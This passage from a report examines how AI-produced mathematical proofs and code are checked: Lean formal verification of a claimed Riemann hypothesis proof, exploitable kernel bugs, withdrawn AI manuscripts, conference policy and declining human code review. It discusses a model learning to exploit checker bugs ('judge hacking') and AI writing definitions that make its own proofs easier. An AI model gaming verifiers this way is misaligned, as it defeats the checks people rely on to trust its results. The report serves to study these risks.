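Some statements are too long to check quickly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since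 a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is weaker when AI writes both the definitions and the proof, because it could write definitions that make the proof easier.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading that much would take one person 34 years.

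Lean users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows four questions from Buzzard's post:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
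| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing the Mathlib statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it. |

The first answer is unusually secure because the prover had no influence over what it had to prove. People wrote the statement, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof existed.

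*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the exported proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels also accepted this version, in a run that took five hours.

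Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide, with a second draft dated two days after the release. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that the theorem was true before anyone could fully explain why.

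In Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second test, people judged solutions by reading them, so unreadable working could lead directly to wrong verdicts. The Riemann proof was far harder to read, but the verdict did not depend on anyone reading it. Reasoning traces in ordinary language have no kernel to check them, so their readability matters more. The evidence on these traces, including the comparison of 12 models described earlier, is still mostly indirect.

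### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program, and a prover could exploit its bugs. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in Lean's kernel. In August 2026, he published two reports on kernel bugs. Rewarding a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof could train it to find and exploit such bugs, which would be a form of judge hacking. The mathematical rules are sound against any prover, but this guarantee holds in practice only if the software follows them.

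The danger of AI agents exploiting bugs in Lean seems mostly theoretical so far. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. That is one expert's experience and not a systematic search, but he works on Lean and wrote about the problem after the Riemann proof.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. Bugs could remain in the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run, so the developers also made a version in a different language, Rust, and a false proof would have to get past both versions.

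As with juries, extra checkers help only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Independently written programs in different languages are less likely to share mistakes than several copies of one language model. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an exported file that could not execute code, in case something in the 17 million lines interfered with the checking.

### Papers with and without formal proofs

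OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model relied less on formal checking. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

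About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a note quoted by the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code were withdrawn, or less than 1%. The actual error rate could be higher, because this figure counts only errors that someone found and OpenAI acknowledged. The total was still three when Buzzard wrote his post five weeks later, which could mean that the other manuscripts are sound or that few people have read them closely.

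Even when a theorem comes with Lean code, the code may not cover the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. A reader who accepted the whole paper because of its code would be relying on a valid check of a different claim.

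For many of the papers, nobody had yet worked through Buzzard's questions systematically. He had no reason to expect failures, but the work takes effort and sometimes expensive hardware. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

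AI can also help people check proofs that no computer has verified. In the same month as Alpöge's release, another mathematician's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### Asking authors to explain their work

Conferences have to judge many papers that have no formal proofs. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The new rules, explained in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but have to disclose how, and reviewers are expected to make their own judgements.

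Each submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which a human author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The video tests the author's understanding, and this is only loosely related to whether the proof is right. An author may clearly explain an argument that contains a subtle error, or poorly explain a correct proof that an AI model wrote. The rule could therefore add false negatives, in the sense used for judges. The organisers accept this because they also want speakers who can answer questions, and they describe the policies as experiments.

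The number of papers could make reviewers less accurate even if AI-written proofs were no harder to judge. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, despite the limit of five per author. The programme committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, every member would have to read about 50. Outside reviewers share the load, but each paper is still likely to get less attention.

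### Twice as much code to review

A similar shortage of attention has appeared in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-authored.

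The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

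Despite this, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence about how accurately reviewers judge code, because the revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty, how many of those reviewers accept, and how many of the accepted ones someone later notices and reverses.

The revert rate can stay the same while reviewers miss a larger share of faulty changes. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and reviewers catch 60 of the faulty ones and accept everything else. If half of the 40 missed faults lead to a reversal, 20 of the 940 accepted changes are reverted, or about 2%. Now suppose AI doubles the number of changes to 2,000 and halves the share that are faulty, so there are still 100 faulty ones, but reviewers catch only 20 of them. If half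 of the 80 missed faults lead to a reversal, 40 of the 1,980 accepted changes are reverted, which is again about 2%. The share of faulty changes that reviewers accept has doubled from 40% to 80%.

Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than the 1.8-fold rise in all changes estimated in the same analysis. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code, but this comparison could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

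There is some evidence that people at one company checked AI-written code before approving it. After adjusting for size, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion. However, the AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

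### Measuring missed faults

Measuring reviewers' accuracy directly requires counting the faults they could have caught. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that in a codebase written entirely by Claude, 15 of 105 episodes of code writing introduced errors that Claude corrected before saving the change to the project's history. Studies based on that history therefore miss these errors. Four were in the program itself. The other 11 involved the tests, which act as an automated judge of the code. Eight of those were errors in the tests, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change.

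*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in small programs and asked AI reviewers to find them. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the reviewing model and on whether the fault was visible in the code. One program treated aircraft maintenance as due only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, though reaching either limit should have been enough. The code is consistent and runs as written, so a reviewer who doesn't know the convention has little reason to object. As with a formal theorem, someone has to know what was intended. A more capable reviewer may know more conventions, but a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant one can't learn it just by reading the code carefully.

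Trust in the prover can also reduce checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), prompted language models reviewed briefs that could contain wrong figures. When told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, although the true rate was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Across all versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed it.

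These reviewers missed errors they could have found with more effort. A more capable prover could also lead people to check less by earning their trust. Less checking may be reasonable if the prover really is right more often, but the remaining errors are then more likely to get through. Under the study's assumptions, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later work.

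None of these three experiments gives a miss rate for people reviewing AI-written code. Wen and colleagues' test with ten student programmers comes closer, but its models are old and one was trained to win approval. A company could measure the rate by planting known faults in changes from weaker and stronger models and sending them through ordinary review. The result might still be too low, since planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* was meant to compare the two, but its drafts contained no natural errors.
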